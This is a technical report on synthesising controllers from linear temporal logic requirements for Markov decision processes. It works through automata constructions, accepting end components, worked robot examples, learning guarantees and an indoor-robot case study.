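# Synthesising controllers from temporal logic with and without a model

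## The problem of computing a controller from a temporal logic requirement

Controller synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a formal statement of what a system should do. For example, an engineer might require that a robot keep travelling between a dock and a work site and never fall into a pit, and an algorithm then computes a rule for choosing the robot's movements. If chance affects the outcome, because wheels slip or doors turn out to be shut, there may be no rule that is certain to succeed, so the algorithm looks for the one with the highest probability of success. Engineers often write the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements on behaviour that goes on forever.

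Verification, the older and more modest task, checks whether an existing controller meets the requirement. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish it from synthesis by outcome. Verification ends in a yes or a counterexample, which is an execution that breaks the requirement, while synthesis ends in a strategy or evidence that none exists. Synthesis is also computationally harder. A fixed controller leaves no choices open, so the system becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. For Markov chains, according to *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013), checking an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough. When the choices are still open, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, and the time can grow double-exponentially with the length of the formula.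 Formulas are usually short, so the worst case is less forbidding than it sounds.

A proof of either kind concerns a model of the system, and a synthesis algorithm cannot correct a wrong model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that engineers used to establish the match between model and system by hand, using ad hoc methods.

### Systems, runs and policies

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a set of actions available in each state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s, a, s′), and for any given s and a these probabilities add up to one over all s′. For use with LTL, each state is also labelled with the basic facts that hold there, such as "the robot is at the dock".

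Suppose a robot's world has four states: dock, hall, site and pit. The robot starts in the hall, where it can head for the dock or the site. If it heads for the dock, it always gets there. If it heads for the site, it gets there with probability 0.9 and slips into the pit, which it cannot leave, with probability 0.1. From the site, its only action leads back to the hall. At the dock, it can stay or return to the hall.

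A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, s₀a₀s₁a₁…, in which every step has a non-zero probability. A policy picks the actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses the general definition, in which a policy takes the history of the run so far and returns a probability for each available action. A memoryless policy looks only at the current state, and a deterministic one never randomises. An MDP and a policy together determine the probability of every set of runs. The probability that a run begins with a given finite sequence is the product of the action and transition probabilities along that sequence.

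### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole infinite run. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, the labels on the states. From these one builds larger formulas with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, "next" and "until". In the compact notation of logicians the grammar is

φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where a is any atomic proposition. "Or", "implies" (→), "eventually" and "always" are abbreviations.

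| Formula | Reading | Holds at a given step of the run when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ holds one step later |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at this step or a later one, and φ holds at every step before that |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at this step or a later one (short for true U φ) |
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at this step and all later ones (short for ¬F¬φ) |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. "Never enter the pit" is G ¬pit, a safety requirement. "Reach the site" is F site. "Visit the dock and the site forever" is a recurrence requirement, written GF dock ∧ GF site, which nests F inside G. At every step of the run, a visit to each place still lies ahead, so the robot visits both infinitely often. Reversing the operators changes the meaning, since FG dock holds when the robot eventually stays at the dock forever.

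Swapping two operators in a temporal logic formula can change the requirement. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, gives a formula for an office robot that should survey the kitchen periodically, enter the meeting room right after each kitchen visit, recharge, keep within wifi range and avoid an epoxy floor. The last clause is printed as ¬G epoxy, which only forbids the robot from being on the epoxy floor at every step of the run. It should be G ¬epoxy, which keeps the robot off that floor throughout. A synthesis algorithm would satisfy the formula as printed, so the resulting controller could let the robot cross the epoxy.

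The satisfaction probability of a formula under a policy is the probability that a run under that policy satisfies it. Synthesis is the search for a policy that maximises this probability. For the four-state robot and the requirement F site ∧ G ¬pit, the maximum is 0.9, achieved by going to the site once, returning, and staying at the dock. The patrol GF dock ∧ GF site ∧ G ¬pit requires infinitely many trips to the site. Each trip succeeds with probability 0.9, so n trips succeed with probability 0.9ⁿ, which tends to zero, and every policy has satisfaction probability 0. The maximum would still be 0 if the slip probability were one in a million, but it would be 1 if the slip probability were exactly zero. A learner that cannot distinguish these two slip probabilities therefore cannot determine whether the maximum is 0 or 1, which causes much of the difficulty of learning controllers for LTL.

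LTL began as a tool for checking software. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted a notion of correctness for programs such as operating systems, which do not normally halt and so cannot be judged by their final output. His system had F and G but neither "next" nor "until", and he mentioned "robot driving programs" in passing as another kind of system the method should cover. Within a decade, Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985) and *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986) extended the approach to probabilistic systems. The 1986 paper rests on the idea that every temporal formula has an automaton accepting exactly the computations that satisfy it. Applications to robotics came later. In *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) cited ground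 robots, unmanned aircraft and steerable surgical needles as machines that engineers had already modelled as MDPs, and computed policies for tasks without an end, such as gathering and uploading data. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reports a noticeable increase in the use of both formal synthesis and probabilistic verification for robots.

### Memory, and how an automaton supplies it

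In an MDP with ordinary discounted rewards some memoryless policy is always optimal. For LTL this fails in general, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Suppose the robot must take a sample at the site once and afterwards keep away so as not to contaminate it:

G ¬pit ∧ F site ∧ G(site → X G ¬site)

In the hall the right action depends on the past. Before the visit the robot should head for the site, and after it for the dock, where it should stay. A policy that remembers this one fact succeeds with probability 0.9. A memoryless policy has to treat both situations alike. If it heads for the site with probability p, it succeeds only when it picks the site first, arrives safely, and then picks the dock, which has probability 0.9·p·(1−p). The best choice, p = ½, gives 0.225. (Randomising is sometimes a good substitute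 for memory. If the robot never slipped, a coin toss in the hall would satisfy GF dock ∧ GF site with probability one.)

An automaton supplies the missing memory. It is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of the run one step at a time. For the sampling task three states are enough: "not yet visited", "visited once" and "failed". The first visit to the site moves the automaton to "visited once". A second visit, or a fall into the pit at any time, moves it permanently to "failed". A policy that depends on both the robot's state and the automaton's state can be memoryless and still act correctly, because the automaton's state records the relevant part of the history. These pairs of states are the states of the product MDP, on which nearly all the algorithms in the field operate.

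Because runs are infinite, the automaton cannot accept by ending in a particular state. The simplest alternative is the Büchi condition, under which some states are marked as accepting and the automaton accepts a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton, but it may be nondeterministic: at some steps it can move in several ways, and it accepts if any sequence of moves would have worked. This is a problem with an MDP because the right move may depend on later random outcomes. It is not always possible to remove the nondeterminism and keep the Büchi condition. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017) gives FG a ∨ FG b as a formula that no deterministic Büchi automaton captures. A run satisfies this formula if, from some point on, a always holds or b always holds,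 and no finite part of the run is enough to tell whether that point has been reached.

One remedy is to use a deterministic Rabin automaton (DRA), which has a richer acceptance condition. A DRA has exactly one move at each step and a list of pairs of state sets (L, K). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. A DRA for FG dock needs only two states, "away" and "at the dock", and the single pair L = {away}, K = {at the dock}. Every LTL formula has an equivalent DRA, though the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

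The limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) keeps the simple Büchi condition but restricts where nondeterministic choices can occur. Its states are divided into an initial part and a final part. The final part contains all the accepting states, its transitions are deterministic, and the automaton never leaves it. The automaton accepts a run if some way of making the earlier choices leads it to visit accepting states infinitely often. For FG a ∨ FG b, it stays in the initial part until it jumps to the final part to check either "a from now on" or "b from now on". If the run later violates the chosen condition, that attempt fails. In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra controller action that changes the automaton's state without moving the robot. The controller can delay the jump until the robot has reached a place where it can remain.

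Sickert and colleagues proved in 2016 that LDBAs are sufficient for all of LTL, a theorem restated in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024). LDBAs were first used to decide whether a formula holds with probability one, and Esparza and colleagues credit the 2016 construction with extending their use to computing the probability itself. Learning methods now often use them instead of DRAs. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give two reasons: a DRA can be doubly exponential in size, and the LDBA's acceptance condition is easier to turn into a reward. The translation from LTL to LDBA is also doubly exponential in the worst case, though it tends to behave better in practice. The second reason matters more for learning, because a return to an accepting state is a simpler reward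 signal than a pair of conditions requiring some states to recur forever and others to stop recurring.

### Three settings behind the word "model-based"

Tumova and colleagues call synthesis "model-based" when the algorithm works offline from an existing robot model. Hau and Abate use the same word for a learner that starts without a model and builds one from experience. A comparison of "model-based" with "model-free" methods therefore means little unless the reader knows which sense is meant. This report uses three names to distinguish the approaches.

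| Setting | What it starts with | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Known-model synthesis | States, actions, labels and every transition probability | The transition probabilities, combined with the automaton |
| Learned-model method | States, actions and labels, plus a system or simulator to sample | Transition counts or a similar summary, and the model estimated from them |
| Model-free method | The same as a learned-model method | Action values or the policy itself, and no transition probabilities |

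Known-model synthesis uses no samples. The quality of its result depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the model, which the engineer has to obtain separately.

A learned-model method estimates the transition probabilities from experience. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues estimates P(s, a, s′) as the fraction of times that taking action a in state s led to s′. The estimate has a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of tries and δ is the accepted chance that the true value falls outside the margin. If the robot slips on 10 of 100 trips to the site and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.14, which is larger than the estimated slip rate of 0.1. After 10,000 trips, the margin is about 0.014. Hau and Abate's method instead stores a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it after each observed step.

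Model-free methods skip the estimate. The best-known, Q-learning, keeps a table with a running guess at the future reward for each pair of state and action, and adjusts it after every step. This takes less storage than counts for every triple (s, a, s′), and a neural network can replace the table when there are too many states to list. But the method needs a reward, and an LTL formula only assigns true or false to an infinite run, not a value to each step. Hau and Abate, who are arguing for a learned model, add that rewards for such tasks tend to be rare, which slows model-free learning.

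How a learner may sample also matters. Yang and colleagues distinguish a generative model, which returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses, from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the learner must continue its current run or return to the initial state. A generative model is much more convenient but seldom available on a physical machine. When the samples come from a simulator, its programmer had to decide how often the wheels slip, so the probabilities are in the simulator even if the learner has no access to them.

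### PAC and asymptotic guarantees

When the model is known, synthesis can guarantee the highest satisfaction probability in the model, or a value as close to it as the numerical computation allows. A learning algorithm has to give a weaker guarantee because it works from random samples, which may be unrepresentative.

Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the user picks a tolerance ε and a failure chance δ. After a stated number of samples, the learner must, with probability at least 1−δ, return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9, and ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, then at least 99 per cent of training sessions must yield a policy that succeeds with probability 0.85 or more. Here δ allows for bad luck in the training data, while the satisfaction probability describes how the finished controller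 performs. Yang and colleagues call a learner sample-efficient if the number of samples grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The idea comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning to classify examples. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Strehl, Li and Littman with the first systematic analyses for finite MDPs, although Yang and colleagues trace the framework back to a 1994 paper by Fiechter.

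For most LTL formulas, a PAC guarantee is possible only if the learner has extra knowledge of the MDP, such as a lower bound on its smallest nonzero transition probability (p_min). For the patrolling robot, the learner could use this bound to calculate how many safe trips it takes to rule out the pit with high confidence.

An asymptotic guarantee needs no such bound but is weaker. It ensures that, with probability one, the satisfaction probability of the learner's current policy converges to the best possible value as learning continues indefinitely. It gives no assurance about the policy after a finite number of samples. For the task of reaching a target state, Palasamudram and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with probability one, every policy their algorithm produces after some finite stage is exactly optimal. The timing of that stage depends on p_min and on the gap between the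 best policies and the next best. The learner knows neither, so a user who stops training cannot tell whether training has reached that stage.

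## The classical algorithm when every probability is known

Known-model synthesis comes from probabilistic verification, where algorithms already computed the highest probability with which an MDP can satisfy a formula. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) adapted these algorithms for robots so that they also return a policy that achieves this maximum. Ding and colleagues' other paper that year, on optimal control of MDPs, looks for the policy that minimises a cost function among those that satisfy the formula with probability 1.

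The algorithm translates the formula into a DRA, forms the product of the DRA and the MDP, finds its accepting end components, and computes the policy most likely to reach one of them. The controller runs that policy with the automaton as its memory. In an example small enough to work through by hand, a robot starts at the entry of a building that also has a dock, a site and a pit.

| Where the robot is | Action | Where the action leads |
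|---|---|---|
| Entry | rough | dock 0.8, pit 0.2 |
| Entry | careful | dock 0.6, still at the entry 0.3, pit 0.1 |
| Dock | direct | site 0.9, pit 0.1 |
| Dock | detour | site 0.5, still at the dock 0.5 |
| Site | return | dock 1 |

The robot cannot leave the pit. The requirement is the earlier patrol formula, GF dock ∧ GF site ∧ G ¬pit, and the robot now also has a slow but safe detour to the site.

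### The automaton and the product MDP

The following automaton tracks the requirement. It starts in "waiting for dock" and reads the label of each place the robot enters.

| Automaton state | On "dock" | On "site" | On "pit" | On no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting for dock | waiting for site | waiting for dock | failed | waiting for dock |
| waiting for site | waiting for site | round complete | failed | waiting for site |
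| round complete | waiting for site | waiting for dock | failed | waiting for dock |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Its single Rabin pair is L = {failed}, K = {round complete}, so it accepts exactly those runs that complete infinitely many rounds and never fail. For longer formulas, engineers leave the translation to a program such as ltl2dstar, which Ding and colleagues used in both papers.

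In the product MDP, each pair (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state has the actions of s, and the transition probabilities are

P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L(s′) is the label of the new state and δ is the automaton's transition function. The automaton adds no randomness of its own. It only follows what happens to the robot. (In the paper on optimal control the automaton reads the label of the state that the robot is leaving, which delays its moves by one step and makes no other difference.)

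Four places and four automaton states make 16 pairs, but the robot can reach only four of them: (entry, waiting for dock), (dock, waiting for site), (site, round complete) and (pit, failed). A graph search finds these and discards the rest. Each place occurs with only one automaton state here, so the policy will need no memory beyond the robot's position. In the sampling task described earlier, the hall would occur twice, once before the visit to the site and once after it.

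### Accepting end components

An end component is a set of product states together with some allowed actions in each of them. No allowed action can lead out of the set, and the allowed actions connect every state in the set to every other. An end component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains no state of L and at least one state of K. A robot that enters an end component can stay there forever by taking only allowed actions.

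For each Rabin pair, the algorithm in *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Svoreňová, Černá and Belta, 2013) deletes the states of L and the actions that can lead to them. It then finds the maximal end components of what remains, meaning end components that are not part of a larger one, and keeps those that contain a state of K. To find maximal end components, it divides the graph into strongly connected parts, removes every action that might leave its part, removes states that have no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes.

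In the example, the algorithm first deletes the pit. It then deletes the actions rough, careful and direct because each can lead to the pit, even though direct works nine times in ten. The entry now has no actions, so the algorithm deletes it too. This leaves the dock with the action detour and the site with the action return. The robot can get from either to the other, and the pair (site, round complete) belongs to K, so this is an accepting end component, and it is the only one.

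The algorithm must delete the states in L before it computes the maximal end components. In the earlier example, the robot can stay at the dock or go back to the hall, and the requirement is FG dock. The dock and the hall together form a maximal end component, which contains "away", a state of L. Testing this component as a whole would reject it and miss the smaller component in which the robot stays at the dock. The definition in *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) has this gap because it applies the test only to the maximal end components of the full product.

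The search never uses the size of a probability, because whether an action can leave a set, or one state can reach another, depends only on which transitions have non-zero probability. It would exclude the action direct even if that action led to the pit only once in a million trips. An engineer who knows which transitions are possible but has only rough estimates of their probabilities will therefore find the right components, and errors in the estimates will affect only the next step.

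### Why reaching a component is enough

Whether a run satisfies the formula depends on what happens infinitely often, so it is not obvious that a calculation about reaching a set of states suffices. The argument that it does has two parts.

Suppose a run takes some action infinitely often, and each time the action has probability p > 0 of leading to a certain state. The chance of missing that state n times in a row is (1−p)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so with probability 1 the run visits the state infinitely often. The states and actions that recur forever therefore form a closed set, which is also connected because the run keeps moving among them. So with probability 1 they form an end component, under any policy, with or without memory. The run satisfies the formula only if this component is accepting, so a policy's satisfaction probability cannot exceed its probability of reaching an accepting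 end component.

Once the robot is in an accepting end component, it can visit K infinitely often with probability 1 without ever entering L. From each state of the component, some route of allowed actions leads to a state of K, and the robot has at least some fixed positive probability of completing that route. If it strays from the route, it is still inside the component and can try again. At the dock, for instance, a detour fails half the time, but ten failures in a row have a probability below 0.001, and endless failure has probability 0. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, proved both halves of the argument for the closely related question of whether any policy satisfies the specification with non-zero probability.

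It follows that the maximum satisfaction probability equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. Let x(p) be this maximum from product state p. It is 1 inside the accepting components and 0 wherever no policy can reach one. Elsewhere it satisfies

x(p) = maxₐ Σₜ P(p, a, t) · x(t).

In the example x is 1 at the dock and the site and 0 in the pit, which leaves a single equation for the entry:

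x = max(0.8, 0.6 + 0.3x).

Rough gives 0.8. Careful, repeated until the robot leaves the entry, gives 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857, so careful is the better choice.

Value iteration solves such equations by starting with x = 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Here it produces 0.8, 0.84, 0.852, 0.8556 and so on. In the first pass, rough has the higher value because it is the better action for a robot with only one attempt. From the second pass on, careful has the higher value because the calculation now gives some value to still being at the entry.

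Linear programming gets the answer in one computation. It minimises the sum of all x(p), subject to x(p) ≥ Σₜ P(p, a, t) · x(t) for every action a. At the entry this means x ≥ 0.8 and x ≥ 0.6 + 0.3x, and the smallest x that satisfies both is 0.857. The constraints make x an upper bound on what any policy can achieve, and the lowest such bound is exact, so minimising x gives the maximum.

Ding and colleagues extract a policy by choosing, in each state, any action whose constraint holds with equality. The paper omits a precaution that this rule needs. Suppose the entry also had an action "wait" that left the robot where it was. The constraint for "wait" is x ≥ x, which always holds with equality, so the rule would permit a controller that waits forever and succeeds with probability 0. An implementation must choose a tied action that also brings the robot closer to an accepting component.

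### Running the policy

At each step the controller observes the robot's position, updates the automaton with that position's label, and looks up the action for the pair of position and automaton state. Outside the accepting components, the action comes from the reachability calculation. Inside one, the controller can use any behaviour that keeps returning to K. Ding and colleagues have the robot take all the allowed actions in rotation, so that it visits every state of the component infinitely often.

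Their pseudocode for the rotation has a flaw. In a state with m allowed actions, it picks the action using the remainder when the current time step is divided by m. Suppose a robot reaches a junction at every even time step and can go left or right. The remainder is always the same, so the robot takes the same road forever, even if the accepting state lies on the other. Keeping a separate counter for each state solves the problem, but having the robot always head for a chosen accepting state is simpler. The policy is then deterministic and depends only on the current product state, and Velasquez and colleagues point out that such policies are enough to achieve the maximum.

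Ding and colleagues also treat the robot's observations as random. For example, the robot may arrive at a loading bay and find another vehicle using it. Each MDP state is therefore a pair of a place and a set of observations, and the probability of arriving at the place is multiplied by the probability of making those observations there. In their case study, an indoor robot repeatedly collects surveillance tasks. Each task is to watch for an event, in region 9 with probability 0.4 and in region 7 otherwise. The robot sees the event on 80 per cent of visits to region 9 and on every visit to region 7. It must finish each task before it collects the next.

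The MDP had 15 states and the automaton 52, so their product had 780. The product had one accepting end component, with 17 states, and the maximum probability of satisfying the specification was 1. The computation took about seven seconds on a laptop. Ding and colleagues chose the robot's motion probabilities arbitrarily, so the study tests only the computation.

### The guarantee

If the MDP is finite, its transition probabilities are exactly correct, and the controller always knows the current state, the algorithm returns a policy whose satisfaction probability is the highest that any policy can achieve, including policies that have unlimited memory or choose actions at random. That probability can still be less than 1. In the example, the best controller ends in the pit one time in seven.

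The real system must also behave like an MDP. Ding and colleagues assume that the robot's motion does not depend on its history and that observations on separate visits are independent. A parking space that is full now will probably still be full a minute later, which would violate the second assumption, and they leave such cases to future work. A later case covers what happens to the guarantee when the numbers in the model are wrong.

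Value iteration approaches the answer from below, and a small change between passes does not prove that the estimate is close. Suppose careful led to the dock with probability 0.0006 and to the pit with probability 0.0001, and otherwise left the robot at the entry. The best value would still be 0.857, since the ratio of success to failure is the same. But the second pass would raise the estimate only from 0.8 to 0.80004, and a program that stopped once the change fell below 0.001 would report 0.800.

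The guarantee also does not cover what a robot does after it has failed. When no accepting component can be reached, every action has the same satisfaction probability, zero, and Ding and colleagues let the controller choose arbitrarily. If a requirement joins "always report to the dock" with "never cross the wet floor", then after one step onto the wet floor the controller no longer has to make the robot report to the dock either. A designer who cares about behaviour after a failure has to specify it separately.

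One way to do so is to maximise the probability of one formula while keeping the probability of another above a threshold. Deterministic policies are then no longer enough. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, give an example with two equally likely starting points. From one, a policy with memory can achieve both the objective and the constraint with certainty. From the other, it can achieve only one of them. If the constraint must hold with probability 0.9, the best policy picks the objective with probability 0.2 at the second starting point and achieves it with probability 0.6 overall, whereas a deterministic policy achieves it with probability at most 0.5. Xuan and Wang compute such policies by linear programming on a product with two automata. They consider only formulas that a finite prefix of a run can satisfy, and note that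 full LTL would again involve accepting end components.

### The cheapest way to satisfy a formula

LTL does not distinguish a robot that visits the dock every minute from one that visits it every year. Many policies often satisfy a formula with probability 1, and the second paper by Ding and colleagues provides a way to choose among them. Every action has a positive cost, such as time or fuel. The formula must have the form GF π ∧ ψ, where π marks an event that has to recur, for instance an upload of data, and ψ is any LTL formula. Each occurrence of π completes a cycle. The goal is to minimise the average cost per cycle, which is the long-run limit of

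expected value of (total cost so far ÷ number of cycles so far),

among all policies that satisfy the whole formula with probability 1. If there is no such policy, the problem has no solution. This excludes the example robot at the entry, whose best probability is 0.857, but not one that starts at the dock.

Suppose a detour costs this second robot 2, a return costs 1, and each arrival at the site completes a cycle. The robot needs two detours on average to get through, so an average cycle costs 2·2 + 1 = 5 and takes three steps. Add an action that lets it wait at the dock for 0.5 per step. Under the older criterion in control theory, average cost per step, waiting forever at 0.5 is better than patrolling at 5/3. The new criterion rules out waiting forever because its average cost per cycle is infinite.

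Ding and colleagues derive a condition under which a policy is optimal within an accepting end component. After rearrangement it reads

h(s) = minₐ [ g(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · h(s′) − λ · (probability that a completes a cycle) ].

Here g(s, a) is the cost of the action, λ is the average cost per cycle, and h(s) is the extra cost of starting from s rather than from a reference state. If λ is subtracted from the total cost each time a cycle is completed, the best policy has an average net cost of zero. With h = 0 at the dock and h = 1 at the site, the detour gives 2 + 0.5 − 2.5 = 0, as it should for λ = 5, while waiting gives 0.5, which is worse.

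The algorithm uses policy iteration. It begins with a policy that keeps returning to K, computes its λ and h from a system of linear equations, and switches each state to an action that gives a lower value on the right-hand side. The new policy must still return to K. If none of the improved policies does, the algorithm stops and labels its last policy "not optimal". That policy still satisfies the formula with probability 1, but a policy with a lower λ may exist. Ding and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates and that a policy labelled "optimal" is optimal. They can guarantee an optimal result in advance only if every memoryless policy on the component settles into a single recurrent set of states, a condition they call heavy.

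Their case study is a delivery robot on a map of ten states. It must pick up items forever and drop each one off before picking up the next:

GF pickup ∧ G(pickup → X(¬pickup U dropoff)).

The automaton had 13 states. The robot could reach 31 of the 130 product states, and 20 of these formed the only accepting end component. The component did not meet the condition for a guaranteed optimum, but the algorithm found the optimal policy within two or three updates from every starting policy tested. From one of them, the cost per pickup fell from 330 to 62.4. In three of the ten places, the resulting policy's action depends on whether the robot is carrying an item, which the automaton's state records.

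The success provides little evidence about the difficult cases, because in this task minimising cost cannot conflict with satisfying the formula. A cycle ends at a pickup, and inside the accepting component the robot cannot reach a second pickup without a drop-off in between. Every policy that keeps completing cycles therefore satisfies the formula.

Svoreňová and colleagues chose a task in which minimising cost conflicts with satisfying the formula. Their robot must keep returning to both a base and a job, with at least one job between visits to the base. The formula is equivalent to the delivery formula with the places renamed, but each cycle now runs from one job to the next. The lowest-cost routine repeats the job without going back to the base, at a cost of 40.5 per job, and so violates the formula. The 2011 algorithm always ended with a policy that has a cost of 50.5.

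They close the gap by having the robot work in rounds. In each round the robot visits the base once and then follows the low-cost routine for a number of jobs that grows from round to round, reaching at least 5,000 in round 100. The robot satisfies the formula with probability 1, and its average cost approaches 40.5 per job as the visits become rarer. In general, such a policy needs unbounded memory. As a practical shortcut, the robot can end a round as soon as the round's average cost is close enough to the optimum. Over five simulated runs of 100 rounds, the robot did 130 jobs per round on average, with a median of 14, at a cost of 40.56 per job.

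Svoreňová and colleagues also remove a restriction that Ding and colleagues do not acknowledge in their 2011 paper, which is that the robot must be able to reach a single accepting end component with probability 1. Suppose the robot first moves at random to one of two separate buildings, with equal probability, and can patrol forever in either. It satisfies the patrol formula with probability 1, but it reaches each building's component with probability only ½, so the 2011 procedure finds no policy. The later method minimises a weighted average over several components, but one of its steps can take time exponential in the size of a component.

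The specification in the job example has a weakness. Under the full version of the optimal policy, the share of time the robot spends visiting the base tends to zero, yet this still meets the requirement to visit "infinitely often". Velasquez and colleagues let the designer bound the long-run share of time spent in given states, and find a policy by integer linear programming. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, object that long-run averages may neglect what happens before the robot settles into its routine. They instead maximise a discounted reward among policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1. Discounting gives early steps more weight.

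### Complexity

Once the product is built, maximising the satisfaction probability takes time polynomial in its size, because finding accepting end components takes at most quadratic time and linear programming takes polynomial time. Each update in the 2011 cost algorithm takes time cubic in the number of states in the component.

The running time grows much faster with the length of the formula than with the size of the MDP. A formula of length n can require a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with 2^O(n) states, and making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that one can decide whether an MDP satisfies a formula with probability 1 under every policy in time doubly exponential in the formula and quadratic in the MDP. Their algorithm uses an automaton that is deterministic only from its accepting states onwards, a forerunner of today's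 LDBA. The previous general bound was triply exponential. Vardi's 1985 paper had included a shortcut that gave a doubly exponential bound, but he later found an error in the shortcut.

They also proved that every algorithm for this problem takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The proof builds an MDP and a formula, both of size proportional to n, that simulate a two-player game on a memory of 2ⁿ cells. The controller plays one side and chance plays the other. After each move, the controller has to write out the memory, and chance then picks a random cell and makes the controller repeat its contents. The formula checks the answers and requires the controller to win the game infinitely often. If the controller's side has no winning strategy, then in each game chance has a small fixed probability of either playing the right moves against the controller or catching it misreporting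 the memory. Over infinitely many games, one of these happens with probability 1. The controller can therefore satisfy the formula only if its side has a winning strategy, and deciding whether it has one takes doubly exponential time. This lower bound does not depend on any unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

Synthesis means deciding whether some policy succeeds, rather than whether all do. *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013) proves that this is just as hard when success means satisfying a formula with probability 1, even for a fragment of temporal logic built only from "eventually"-type operators.

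In practice, automata are usually far smaller than the bound, and their size depends on the translation as well as the requirement. The delivery formula and the base-and-job formula are equivalent, yet Ding and colleagues used an automaton with 13 states and Svoreňová and colleagues used one with five. For long formulas, the translation itself can be the obstacle. In 2013, *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* warned that PRISM, a widely used verification program, might fail on such formulas because it had to make the automaton deterministic. The MDP can also become large, since each observation that may or may not occur at a place can double the number of states for that place.

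## Robots whose models were measured or approximated

The classical algorithm takes every transition probability as given. For a physical robot, someone first has to measure or estimate these probabilities, which can take far longer than computing the policy.

### An indoor robot and its simulator

In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012) built a model of a small wheeled robot and compared the model's predictions with what the robot did. The robot drove through corridors and intersections between movable foam walls. Radio tags on the floor marked the border of each region, so the robot could always identify the region it was in. Four low-level controllers let it follow the road, turn left, turn right or go straight, but they were unreliable. For example, the robot could miss a turn if it failed to detect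 the side road in its laser readings.

Lahijanian and colleagues made each state a pair of regions, the previous one and the current one. With one state per region, the model would not be an MDP, because both the direction the robot faces in an intersection and the result of turning left depend on the corridor it came from. A small environment with nine corridors and five intersections has 34 such states, and a larger one with 13 corridors and eight intersections has 52.

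The probabilities came from a simulator that reproduced the response times, control errors and laser noise measured on the real robot. The researchers ran 500 simulated trials of every controller available in each state and counted the outcomes. By the error formula given earlier, 500 trials are enough to estimate a probability to within about 0.06 at 95 per cent confidence. The larger environment has 86 combinations of state and controller, so it needed 43,000 trials. Building the model took about eight hours, and computing a policy from it took less than a tenth of a second. On the physical robot, at half a minute each, the same trials would have taken 15 days of continuous running.

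The researchers then picked four of the transition distributions at random and measured them on the robot. Statistical tests found no significant difference from the simulator. Finally, they ran two complete policies 35 times each in the small environment. They had written the requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a relative of LTL that can also put bounds on probabilities, but both of these requirements are single "until" formulas that LTL can express just as well. The looser one is

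(safe ∨ relatively safe) U destination.

The stricter one allows relatively safe regions only where medical supplies are available.

| Requirement | Predicted from the MDP | 500 simulated runs | 35 runs of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.229 |
| Looser | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.629 |

The robot's results agree closely with simulation, but 35 runs of each policy are few. The robot succeeded 8 times under the first policy and 22 times under the second, so the true success rates could plausibly be from about 12 to 39 per cent for the first and 46 to 77 per cent for the second. Lahijanian and colleagues conclude that experiment and simulation match "with a minimum certainty of 0.95". That misreads their tests, because failing to find a difference in a small sample does not make it 95 per cent certain that there is none.

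The simulated runs are a more precise test, but they only check the MDP against the simulator. For the five probabilities the paper compares this way, the gaps range from 0.015 to 0.034, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.02. The researchers suspect that the robot's motion still depends slightly on its earlier past, which would violate the MDP assumption, but most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

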